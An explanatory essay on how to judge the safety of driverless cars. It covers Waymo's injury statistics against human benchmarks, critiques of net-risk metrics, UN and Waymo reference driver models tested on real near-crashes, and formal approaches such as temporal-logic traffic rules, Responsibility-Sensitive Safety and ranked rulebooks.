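Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a large fleet can already compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the biggest such comparison. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 82% fewer injury crashes (841 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (55 fewer). Waymo counts anyone hurt, inside or outside its cars, and includes crashes that were someone else's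 fault.

Waymo's benchmark is the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk or tired. It uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where it operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. After these adjustments, the human rate is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo.

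Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and those were also down by 82%.

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals and finds the overall reductions statistically significant. Its published figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with roughly 1,024 expected from human drivers. If the human rate is exactly right, the uncertainty due to chance puts the reduction between about 79% and 85%. For serious and fatal injuries, the figures imply about three crashes, compared with 58 expected, and the range is wider, at about 85% to 99%. Neither range includes errors in the human benchmark, such as a wrong estimate of unreported crashes.

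The human benchmark also explains much of the difference in Waymo's results between cities. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco but 65% lower in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 crashes per million miles, while the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

None of this shows how Waymo compares with human drivers on deaths. Its mileage is close to the 273 million derived above, but that figure assumes no deaths and uses a national rate that includes motorways and country roads. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and says it has not yet driven far enough for a significant result. Instead it points to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The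 simulation is useful evidence, but it covers only crashes that human drivers caused, so it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, supports the main result on a smaller scale, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute removed duplicate and irrelevant reports, then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

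IIHS was more critical of the federal reporting system. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have also pointed out that Waymo's figures come only from urban roads it has mapped in advance. The figures are therefore poor evidence about driving in snow or at motorway speeds.

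The European definition requires a comparison with "comparable transportation services", which for a robotaxi would presumably mean taxis. Waymo says no public data exist for such a comparison, because nobody publishes both the crashes and the mileage of taxis or ride-hailing cars. The nearest substitute may be an insurance study covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of models from 2018 to 2021, so the age of the other cars explains little of the difference.

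### What a net figure can hide

Even a correct and favourable figure for net risk leaves out things that people care about. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that "safer than a human driver" is far too superficial a test. The problems they list include the difficulty of finding a like-for-like human baseline, the transfer of risk from one group to another, and negligent driving by the computer.

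As a hypothetical example of risk transfer, suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths, 70 among car occupants and 30 among pedestrians. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet causes 35 deaths among car occupants and 45 among pedestrians. Total deaths are 20% lower, so the fleet has a positive risk balance, but pedestrian deaths are 50% higher. Pedestrians get little of the benefit unless they also ride in the cars.

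Waymo's record shows no such transfer. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The smallest reduction in any of the main crash types was 48%, for rear-end collisions. These figures largely resolve the objection for Waymo's injury record as a whole, but it remains open for companies that keep their mileage private and for smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, that the published categories do not separate.

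Negligent driving is harder to detect in aggregate figures, because one careless act barely changes them. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), another paper by Koopman and Widen, cites a Cruise robotaxi that ran into the back of a bus. A crash like that would hardly alter the injury rate of a large fleet, but a human driver who hit a bus in plain view could not excuse it by pointing to years of safe driving.

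A software update can also cause thousands of cars to start making the same mistake at once, which rarely happens with human drivers. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that a fleet with a positive risk balance may lose it when the developer changes the software or equipment, or expands the area of operation. It also warns that a favourable total can conceal risk "hot spots". Waymo pools crashes from all its software releases, which gives it enough data for a firm comparison but means that a recent decline in safety takes longer to show up.

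A defender of net figures can reply that people injured by human drivers matter just as much, and that there are more of them. If a fleet lowers every pedestrian's risk, each pedestrian has a reason to want it on the road, even though its mistakes will injure some of them. This is a good argument for allowing the fleet to operate, but it offers little justification for leaving a known fault in place, since fixing it would make pedestrians even safer.

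### The cost of waiting

Meeting additional criteria can take time, and people die in ordinary crashes in the meantime. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that estimates how many lives such a delay could cost. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and become about 90% safer by 2035. In another, regulators keep them off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. The model estimates that the early start would save 1.1 million American lives by 2070, compared with 580,000 for the late start.

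Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in all of them over the long term, and in most over the near term. RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the work.

The result depends largely on the assumption that cars improve faster once many of them are on the road. If developers can learn as much from simulation and small fleets, delaying deployment would lead to fewer additional deaths. The model also assumes that the public will keep accepting the cars. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

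Releasing cars as soon as they are 10% safer also poses a practical problem. Nobody could know they were that much safer, at least for deaths, without something like the 51 billion miles calculated above.

The harm done by a delay depends on its length and on the size of the fleet. A fleet that halves the death rate prevents about half a death for every 100 million miles it drives. At Waymo's reported rates, a fleet avoids about 20 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance. Delaying a small fleet by a month to correct a known fault therefore does little harm, unless it also slows the growth of every later fleet. Waiting two decades for near-perfection would do a great deal of harm. The harm from delay is thus a strong reason to reject a demand for perfection, but a much weaker reason to reject the criteria that Koopman and Widen want to add.

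### Using several criteria at once

Koopman (2024) treats a better net result than human drivers as only a starting point, and adds conditions such as not transferring risk to vulnerable people. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, he described this as satisfying several constraints together: the developer first makes the vehicle acceptable on each of them, and only then optimises for safety or profit. A developer might adopt these five:

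- The fleet's rate of serious injuries is below the human rate, with 95% confidence.
- No group of road users suffers more injuries than it would with human drivers.
- The developer corrects the cause of any crash that a competent and careful driver would have avoided.
- The developer adopts every further safety measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate.
- Each software update and each new area has to meet the same conditions.

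Testing the third condition requires a model of such a driver, and building one is a substantial problem. Testing the first two requires miles of driving, and the evidence arrives in stages. The table applies the 3/*n* rule to Waymo's human benchmarks and, for deaths, to the national rate.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles without one to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
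| Crash injuring a pedestrian | 0.34 | 9 million |
| Crash with a serious or fatal injury | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 273 million |

A developer can therefore start with a small fleet and expand it as each comparison becomes possible. This limits the early risk even if the car is unsafe. A fleet three times as deadly as human drivers would cause, on average, 0.03 deaths in its first million miles, and injuries would probably have made the problem clear by then. The cars also reach the road years before anyone can compare deaths, which addresses much of Kalra and Groves's concern. Kalra and Paddock likewise recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

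Adding criteria also makes a good fleet more likely to fail by chance. If a developer checks ten groups, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fleet that is no worse for any group still has a 40% chance of failing at least one check. If the developer instead has to prove an improvement for every group, the smallest groups will delay the release longest, because they have the fewest crashes to count. Somebody has to choose between those errors, preferably before the results are in. Koopman recommends that companies state their release criteria in advance and then track them, which would make it harder to drop a group whose figures had turned out badly.

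## Modelling a competent and careful driver

If a developer promises to correct the cause of any crash that a competent and careful driver would have avoided, it has to know what that driver would have done. Courts are used to such questions, but a simulation needs numbers, such as how quickly the driver starts braking. Regulators and companies have built several reference driver models to supply those numbers, but the same collision can be avoidable under one model and unavoidable under another.

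### The legal wording

The new UN rules, including Regulation No. 185, measure an ADS against a "competent and careful human driver", in the wording reported by Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN News (2026) shortened this to a "competent" driver, which omits the harder requirement, care. Competence is mostly skill, such as braking in time, while care includes what a driver does before any skill is needed, such as slowing down where children are around.

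Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to frame the statement of safety principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that British roads become safer than they would otherwise be. The two adjectives were already familiar from British criminal law, under which driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. A court applies that test after the event and can consider all the circumstances, whereas an engineer has to apply it in advance.

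Neither the UN principle nor the British Act sets a numerical standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents US carmakers, supported the global regulation overall but, like Consumer Reports, objected to the lack of objective criteria. It wanted performance metrics tied to particular traffic scenarios. An older UN regulation already includes some metrics of this kind.

### The fixed-delay driver in Regulation No. 157

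UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway. Annex 3 of the regulation sets out two reference driver models for sorting dangerous events into preventable and unpreventable ones. If the modelled driver could have avoided a collision, the automated system must avoid it too.

The annex covers three kinds of event. In a cut-in, another car moves into the lane just ahead. In a cut-out, the car in front leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle. In the third, the car in front brakes suddenly.

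The simpler reference driver has fixed delays. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. The other car can wander up to 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane without any response.
2. Once it goes further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the car starts to slow, which makes a total delay of 1.15 seconds.
4. If the cars are then less than 2 seconds from colliding, the driver brakes. On a dry road, the braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

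The modelled driver never steers. The annex bases the values on attentive drivers whose cars have driver-assistance systems, so the model doesn't quite represent an unaided human. The regulation doesn't explain where the values came from, although the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has published some of the background.

### A cut-in at 60 km/h

Suppose a car with an ADS is passing a standing queue at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) when another car pulls out into its lane and stops. As at the hidden crossing, the distance needed to stop is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. With a delay of 1.15 seconds and braking at 0.774 g, the car travels 19.2 metres before it brakes and 18.3 metres while braking, so it needs about 37 metres to stop.

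For comparison, crash investigators often assume a delay of 1.5 seconds for ordinary drivers, a figure that is not in Regulation No. 157. With that delay, the car would travel 25 metres before braking and need about 43 metres in all to stop.

If the other car pulls out 40 metres ahead, the driver with the shorter delay stops with 2.5 metres to spare, so the collision counts as preventable and an ADS that hits the other car has failed. The driver with the longer delay hits it at about 25 km/h, so under that model the collision counts as unpreventable and the ADS is excused. The two results differ only because the assumed human reaction delay differs by 0.35 seconds.

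These distances ignore the time braking takes to build up. Including it adds about 5 metres to each, which makes them 42 and 48 metres. The cut-in at 40 metres is then unpreventable for both drivers, and the disputed cases are those between 42 and 48 metres. The verdict therefore depends on assumptions about the brakes as well as the driver. If the other car keeps moving at 40 km/h, only the difference in speed matters, and the drivers need just 8 and 10 metres or so, again ignoring the build-up.

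An ADS can also meet a human benchmark without preventing every collision that a machine could avoid. In the original example, an ADS that starts braking after 0.2 seconds would need about 27 metres to stop, including brake build-up. It could therefore avoid every collision between 27 and 42 metres, all of which count as unpreventable under the fixed-delay driver model. According to the annex, an ADS may be able to prevent some "unpreventable" collisions. A developer working under ALARP would have to use that advantage unless the cost was grossly disproportionate, but a developer who only had to meet the human benchmark would not.

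### The fuzzy safety model

The other reference driver in Annex 3 anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. It is named after fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "too close" can be partly true, with a truth value between 0 and 1.

The model first checks whether the two cars' paths will cross. It divides the sideways gap between them by the speed at which the other car is drifting over, which gives the time until the cars would touch. It then calculates how long the ADS vehicle would take to get completely past. There is a potential risk if the time until the cars would touch is shorter than the passing time plus a safety margin of 0.1 seconds.

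Next, the model compares the distance ahead with two thresholds. With the values in the annex, they are

*d*(safe) = 0.75*v* + *v*²/8 − *w*²/14 + 2

*d*(unsafe) = 0.75*v* + *v*²/12 − *w*²/14

where *v* is the speed of the ADS vehicle and *w* that of the other car, both in metres per second. The 0.75 is the reaction time in seconds. The other numbers assume that the ADS vehicle brakes comfortably at 4 m/s² or as hard as it can at 6 m/s², that the other car can brake at 7 m/s², and that 2 metres should remain between them when they stop. Between the thresholds, the degree of danger rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, and the braking rises with it up to 4 m/s². A separate measure of imminent danger uses the cars' predicted positions after the reaction time and can raise the braking to 6 m/s².

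For the car that stops in the lane, the model calls for light braking from about 51 metres away (the annex subtracts a further 2 metres from the measured gap), at least 4 m/s² from about 47 metres, and the full 6 m/s² at 36 metres.

The model is much more cautious on a fast road. Suppose the ADS vehicle travels at 100 km/h and a car 45 metres ahead in the next lane travels at 64 km/h. The other car drifts towards the ADS vehicle's lane at 0.3 m/s, with 1.5 metres of sideways space between them. At that rate they would touch in 5 seconds, but the ADS vehicle would need 5.4 seconds to get past, assuming both cars are 4.5 metres long. The model therefore registers a risk. Because 45 metres is well inside the unsafe distance at that speed, it brakes at 4 m/s², although most drivers would take such a slow drift for ordinary wandering.

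### Comparing the models with real drivers

Until recently, nobody had published a test of these models on real emergencies. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tested both on 38 near-crashes recorded in the United States. The recordings came from a study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar for up to three years. In each event, a slower car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time.

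The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements from the video and replaced the volunteer's braking with a model's response. The other car repeated its original path. With no response, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a collision.

| | Fixed-delay driver | Fuzzy safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Response begins | Other car is over 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | Paths will cross and the gap is too short |
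| Delay before braking | 1.15 s | 0.75 s |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Braked earlier than the volunteer | 7 events | 28 events |
| Braked later, without a collision | 24 events | 10 events |
| Braked later and collided | 3 events | 0 events |
| Did not brake | 4 events | 0 events |

The fixed-delay driver braked a median of half a second later than the volunteers. In the recordings, 63% of the volunteers braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane, but the fixed-delay driver did so in only 35% of its responses. Its three collisions all happened when the other car moved across quickly. Real drivers tend to react faster when a situation is more urgent, but the model's delays are always the same, so a car that moves across faster gets further over the line before the model brakes. For example, if a car 1.8 metres wide starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane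 and drifts over at 0.5 m/s, it is about 10 centimetres across the line when the fixed-delay driver brakes. At 1.5 m/s, it is 1.25 metres across.

The fuzzy model erred in the other direction, with a median response 0.7 seconds earlier than the volunteers'. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before them, and once it reacted to a car still two lanes away. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* had reported similar behaviour in ordinary motorway traffic, where the model often braked for cars that never crossed the lane line.

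Olleja and colleagues conclude that the fixed-delay driver is not competent and careful in these situations and that the fuzzy model is too careful. The evidence against the fixed-delay driver is fairly strong, because the volunteers were ordinary motorists and a model of a careful driver should not crash where they did not. However, the sample favours the humans because it contains only events in which the volunteer avoided a crash, and it leaves out drivers who were distracted or who steered instead of braking. A fairer test would include crashes, as the researchers recommend.

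A reference driver that brakes too late excuses an ADS for collisions that ordinary people avoid. If it brakes too early, the standard becomes stricter than the law's wording, because the reference driver may already have slowed for a harmless drift when the real cut-in begins. For a regulator concerned mainly with injuries, braking too early is probably the better error, as long as the model is only used to sort test cases. If a developer copied the model into the car's controls, the car would brake unnecessarily in front of other traffic.

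The annex offers both models as guidance and does not rank them, so a manufacturer has reason to prefer whichever model is more lenient for its system.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses its own reference driver, NIEON, short for a non-impaired road user with eyes on the conflict. This driver is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Waymo's researchers accept that no such person exists, since even careful people glance away.

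NIEON's response time varies with how quickly events contradict what the driver expected. In a cut-in, the driver expects the other car to stay in its lane. Analysts mark the moment when the first evidence against this appears and the moment when the cut-in has become obvious. The model calculates the response time from the interval between the two, using a relationship that the researchers fitted to real crashes and near-crashes. The modelled driver responds quickly to a car that swerves across, because the cut-in is obvious almost at once, and more slowly to one that drifts, because the movement takes longer to interpret. This gives the model some of the sensitivity to urgency that Olleja and colleagues found missing from the UN models.

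In 2022 Waymo published a comparison of NIEON and its own ADS in reconstructions of fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona. Each took the place of the driver responding to someone else's mistake. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, while Waymo's ADS avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

The drivers NIEON replaced had not started these conflicts, yet most of the crashes would not have happened if those drivers had been fully attentive. An attentive driver is therefore a far harder standard to meet than the average driver, whose lapses are included in the crash rates Waymo uses as a benchmark for its fleet.

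The comparison between NIEON and the ADS is less conclusive. The percentages correspond to 10 and 12 crashes out of 16, and a difference of two is weak evidence of how they would compare in other crashes. The injury figures are more informative because they also count crashes that became less severe. The ADS left 7% of the original injury risk and NIEON left 16%. But Waymo designed the reference driver, chose the crashes and ran its own software, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

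Such results are one of several kinds of evidence in Waymo's safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) separates hazards in the vehicle's behaviour from hazards in its architecture and in the running of the service. For behaviour, it also sets acceptance criteria according to the vehicle's role in a conflict. The role matters here because comparing the ADS with a reference driver who responds well to other people's mistakes does not test whether the ADS creates conflicts itself.

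### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Waymo added that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

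If that is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared the child a worse injury. A collision at 14 mph involves more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. If both drivers approach at 17 mph and brake at a constant 7.6 m/s², starting to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner accounts for the whole difference in impact speed.

The obvious reply is that a careful driver would already have slowed down. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had used appropriate caution, given the nearby school and the young pedestrians. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also nearby. A parent driving down that street would have had plenty of warning that a child might run out, even with no child in view.

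Waymo's comparison could not settle that question if the modelled human approached at the same 17 mph as the car. By a rough calculation, if that human takes one second to start braking and still hits the child at 14 mph, the child must have appeared almost 9 metres ahead. A driver with the same delay who approached at 13 mph (21 km/h) would have stopped in 8 metres, before reaching the child. Slowing by 4 mph would have helped more than the car's faster reaction. On the same assumptions, the Waymo car would have stopped in time from about 16 mph, but the published speeds are too rounded to support a margin that small.

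Waymo's speed of 17 mph was already slow for a city street, and many human drivers would have been going faster. A car that crawled past every parked vehicle would also be of little use. But the standard is a careful driver, who might have gone slower near a school at drop-off time. NIEON models the seconds after something surprising happens, and much of what people mean by care comes earlier. The UN models have the same limitation, since they take the speeds and distances at the start of each event as inputs.

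### Guidance without a preferred model

The guidance that accompanies the 2026 UN rules allows for more than reaction times. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed an explanation of the competent and careful driver that distinguished reference-driver approaches from behaviour-based ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In a reference-driver approach, the manufacturer compares its ADS with a model like those above. In a behaviour-based approach, it identifies what careful drivers do, such as slowing beside parked cars near a school, and shows that the ADS does the same. The UK government (2026) used the behaviour-based approach in its own draft safety principles.

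Under the revised version, no approach ranks above another, and manufacturers may combine them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers are also asked to account for national differences and to select and interpret data on human drivers appropriately. The working party submitted the full guidance document to WP.29's November 2026 session, with adoption planned for March 2027.

Leaving the models in Regulation No. 157 out of the new rules was sensible, given how they performed. A fixed model would have preserved its errors in law, and it would have suited motorway cut-ins better than school streets. But without one, an approval authority has to judge each manufacturer's idea of a careful driver on its merits. The authority could at least require both a reference driver, which tests the response to a sudden event, and a list of behaviours, which can cover the driving that leads up to it.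 It could also ask for proof that any model performs as well as real drivers in recorded emergencies.

Koopman and Widen would rely less on models. They would decide whether a computer has driven negligently by the test that negligence law applies to people. Under their reasonable-driver standard, an ADS would owe other people on the road the same duty of care as a human driver, and the manufacturer would be responsible for any breach. An injured person would have to show that the ADS drove less carefully than a reasonable human would have in the same situation, and that this caused the injury. The injured person would not have to find a defect in the software, which can require expensive experts and access to the company's code.

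The standard applies to one event at a time, and a fast reaction would not excuse approaching too fast. In a case like the one in Santa Monica, a court would ask whether a reasonable driver would have passed those double-parked cars at 17 mph. Waymo's simulated human would help to answer a different question, whether quicker braking could have prevented the harm.

Engineers cannot test a car against "reasonable" before release because the word does not specify a measurable value. Courts rule only after somebody has been hurt, different juries may disagree, and minor injuries seldom reach court. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by specifying in advance which signs of danger should make the car slow down, and by how much.

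## Writing rules of conduct that a machine can check

Traffic law already sets out when drivers must slow down, keep back or give way. Legislators wrote it for people, who can judge what "a sufficient distance" means on a wet evening, but a machine needs a definition. Engineers have developed three main approaches. They translate traffic rules into formal logic, derive rules that provably prevent a car from causing a collision, or rank the rules so that the car can break a minor one to keep a more important one.

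### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds terms such as "always", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, so that a computer can check a rule against a planned or recorded drive. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, applied it to German law for dual carriageways. Their rules have the form

always (premise → conclusion)

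where the premise describes when the rule applies and the conclusion describes what the car must then do. For example, German law forbids a driver to speed up while another vehicle is overtaking. With the values they chose, this becomes

always (another vehicle is close by on the left, within 3 metres → do not accelerate at more than 0.5 m/s²)

A computer can easily check the formula, but the formula doesn't quite match the law. For example, when a traffic jam clears and two cars pull away side by side, the formula forbids the car on the right to accelerate normally, even though nobody is overtaking it.

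Exceptions to a rule go into its premise. The ban on passing on the right, for instance, does not apply in acceleration lanes, in lanes that split off from the main road, in dense traffic, or in towns unless the road is a motorway. The law gives no figure for dense traffic, so Esterle and colleagues chose eight or more vehicles within 20 metres. The law also requires an overtaking driver to be "substantially" faster than the other vehicle. They set this difference at 10 km/h, a figure from a court ruling about lorries.

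Formalising the law also exposed a contradiction in it. Traffic already on a motorway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let the merging cars in one at a time. The German code has no provision for which rule prevails. Drivers usually work this out as they merge, but a programmer has to choose a rule in advance.

The researchers then checked their formulas against recorded traffic in Germany and China. About one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind, and the German drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time. Either people often break these rules or the formulas are stricter than the law, and the recordings alone can't show which. Either way, a car that obeyed the formulas exactly would merge more cautiously than much of the traffic around it.

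Researchers working by hand have so far translated only selected rules, including some for intersections, motorways and overtaking. *TR2MTL* (2024) describes a way to translate rules with a language model. This could speed up drafting, but someone with legal knowledge would still have to decide questions such as how many cars make traffic dense.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The second approach starts from the duty of care in negligence law. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They reduced the duty of care to five rules:

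- Do not hit anyone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Do not insist on right of way if others fail to give it.
- Take care where visibility is limited.
- Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

They then expressed these rules mathematically. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) explains that RSS is more a way to break safety down into checkable conditions than a method of driving.

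For the first rule, the condition is a minimum distance from the car in front:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*c*

- *d* is the distance between the front of the rear car and the back of the car ahead (zero if the formula gives a negative number).
- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* the speed of the car ahead.
- *ρ* is the rear car's response time.
- *a* is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time.
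- *b* is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- *c* is the hardest braking expected of the car ahead.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the car ahead may brake at up to 8 m/s². If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s², the safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the distance falls to about 36 metres.

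Choosing *b* therefore determines how cautiously the rear car must drive to protect the people in front. If a developer assumes 6 m/s² but the road is slippery and allows only 4 m/s², a car that keeps the shorter distance can hit the stopped car ahead at about 46 km/h. But the longer distance leaves a 2.8-second gap at this speed, and in busy traffic other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values, because they determine what every driver may assume about the others.

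When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never run into the car ahead, as long as the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than *c*. A developer could allow for harder braking by assuming that the car ahead might stop instantly. The safe distance in the example would then be 81.5 metres, and they point out that traffic could not flow normally if cars made this assumption.

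IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 and amended in 2025, lists the minimum assumptions that developers must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of whether a driver passing a pedestrian should expect the pedestrian to jump sideways into the road. Most drivers do not expect this, and a car that did would have to pass every bus stop very slowly. The answer might be different outside a school. A companion guide from IEEE (2024) describes ways to choose and validate the values for a particular setting, but the IEEE working group warns that following the guide does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

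RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident, which is a narrower goal than preventing harm. Suppose an ADS brakes hard for an object that is not there and the driver behind runs into it. Under the following-distance rule, the driver behind is responsible for being too close, even though the ADS's error led to the injury. The fifth rule narrows the gap between blame and harm by requiring the car to avoid accidents that others would cause where it can, but a car can meet all five rules and still frighten a cyclist or brake needlessly in traffic. In a safety case, an RSS proof is therefore good support for the claim that the ADS does not cause certain collisions, but much weaker support for the top claim that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk.

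### Ranking the rules

A car can't always obey every rule at once. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the developer nuTonomy handled this. Each rule scores a possible course of action by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. The score for speeding might be the time spent above the limit. For hitting a person, it might be the energy transferred to the body, so that the car still slows as much as possible when it cannot avoid a collision.

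A rulebook ranks these rules. If the ranking is complete, the software compares two plans on the most important rule and moves to the next only if the plans tie. In one example, an obstacle blocks the lane and the car is too close to stop. Avoiding a collision ranks above staying on its side of a double line, so the car crosses the line.

The method is less straightforward when nobody is in immediate danger. Suppose a car catches up with a slow cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line, and the opposite lane is empty. With invented scores, its three options might compare as follows:

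| Rule, most important first | Stay behind | Squeeze past in the lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hit anyone (collision energy) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the cyclist 1.5 m (metres short) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Keep off the solid line (seconds across it) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Avoid delay (seconds lost) | 90 | 0 | 0 |

Squeezing past fails on the second rule. Under the third rule, staying behind is better than crossing the line, so the car stays behind. If the developer swaps the order of the last two rules, the car crosses the line instead.

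Neither order is quite right. With the first, the car would follow the cyclist for an hour rather than enter an empty lane, and with the second it would cross the line to save one second. The developer could count only delays longer than 30 seconds, but choosing that threshold is another value judgement.

The usual alternative is to weight each concern and add up the scores. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) did this for a simulated car behind a cyclist in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*. They scored four manoeuvres from three points of view: a policymaker who wants the car to stay in its lane, a driver who wants to make progress, and a cyclist who wants room and dislikes being followed closely for long. With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest, but other weights put different manoeuvres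 first.

That result is a good argument for ranking at least some rules. The main reason to cross the line is to give the cyclist room, but the weighted total favoured the overtaking manoeuvre that gave the least room. A rulebook with clearance near the top would have excluded it. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, add that suitable weights vary greatly between situations and are easy to misinterpret. They rank rules written in a form of temporal logic that also measures how badly a car breaks them. When their simulated car passes a broken-down vehicle, one rule requires it to return to its lane eventually. The car may therefore leave the lane, but a plan in which it never returns ranks lower.

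### Who decides the order

People have to agree on how to rank the rules. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) collected 19 driving rules and calculated that there are more than 10³⁵ ways to order them. To make the choice manageable, they grouped the rules, with collision avoidance at the top and passenger comfort at the bottom.

When tested on 92 traffic scenes for which people had said which of two manoeuvres they preferred, the rulebook agreed with the majority about 81% of the time. This is close to the rate for the typical participant, who agreed with the combined preference about 84% of the time. Choosing the best order of rules for each scene separately raised the rulebook's figure only to 86%.

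In one of the disagreements, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The rulebook favoured swerving to give them more space, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had created the situation. People seem to care about who caused a problem as well as how large the gap is, and the distance rule did not account for who caused it.

The wording of a single rule also matters. Chang and colleagues first required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road, then only its centre point. This changed the preferred manoeuvre in 69 comparisons, although the ranking of the rules stayed the same. A regulator that approved the rules' ranking but not their definitions would therefore leave much of the decision to the developer.

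Censi and colleagues suggest that national regulation, based on public debate, should ideally set the priorities, and that developers should settle only what the regulation leaves open. The German ethics commission's rule that people come before property and animals is one such priority. Most conflicts in ordinary traffic are less clear-cut, and the 2026 UN rules leave manufacturers to justify how they resolve them.

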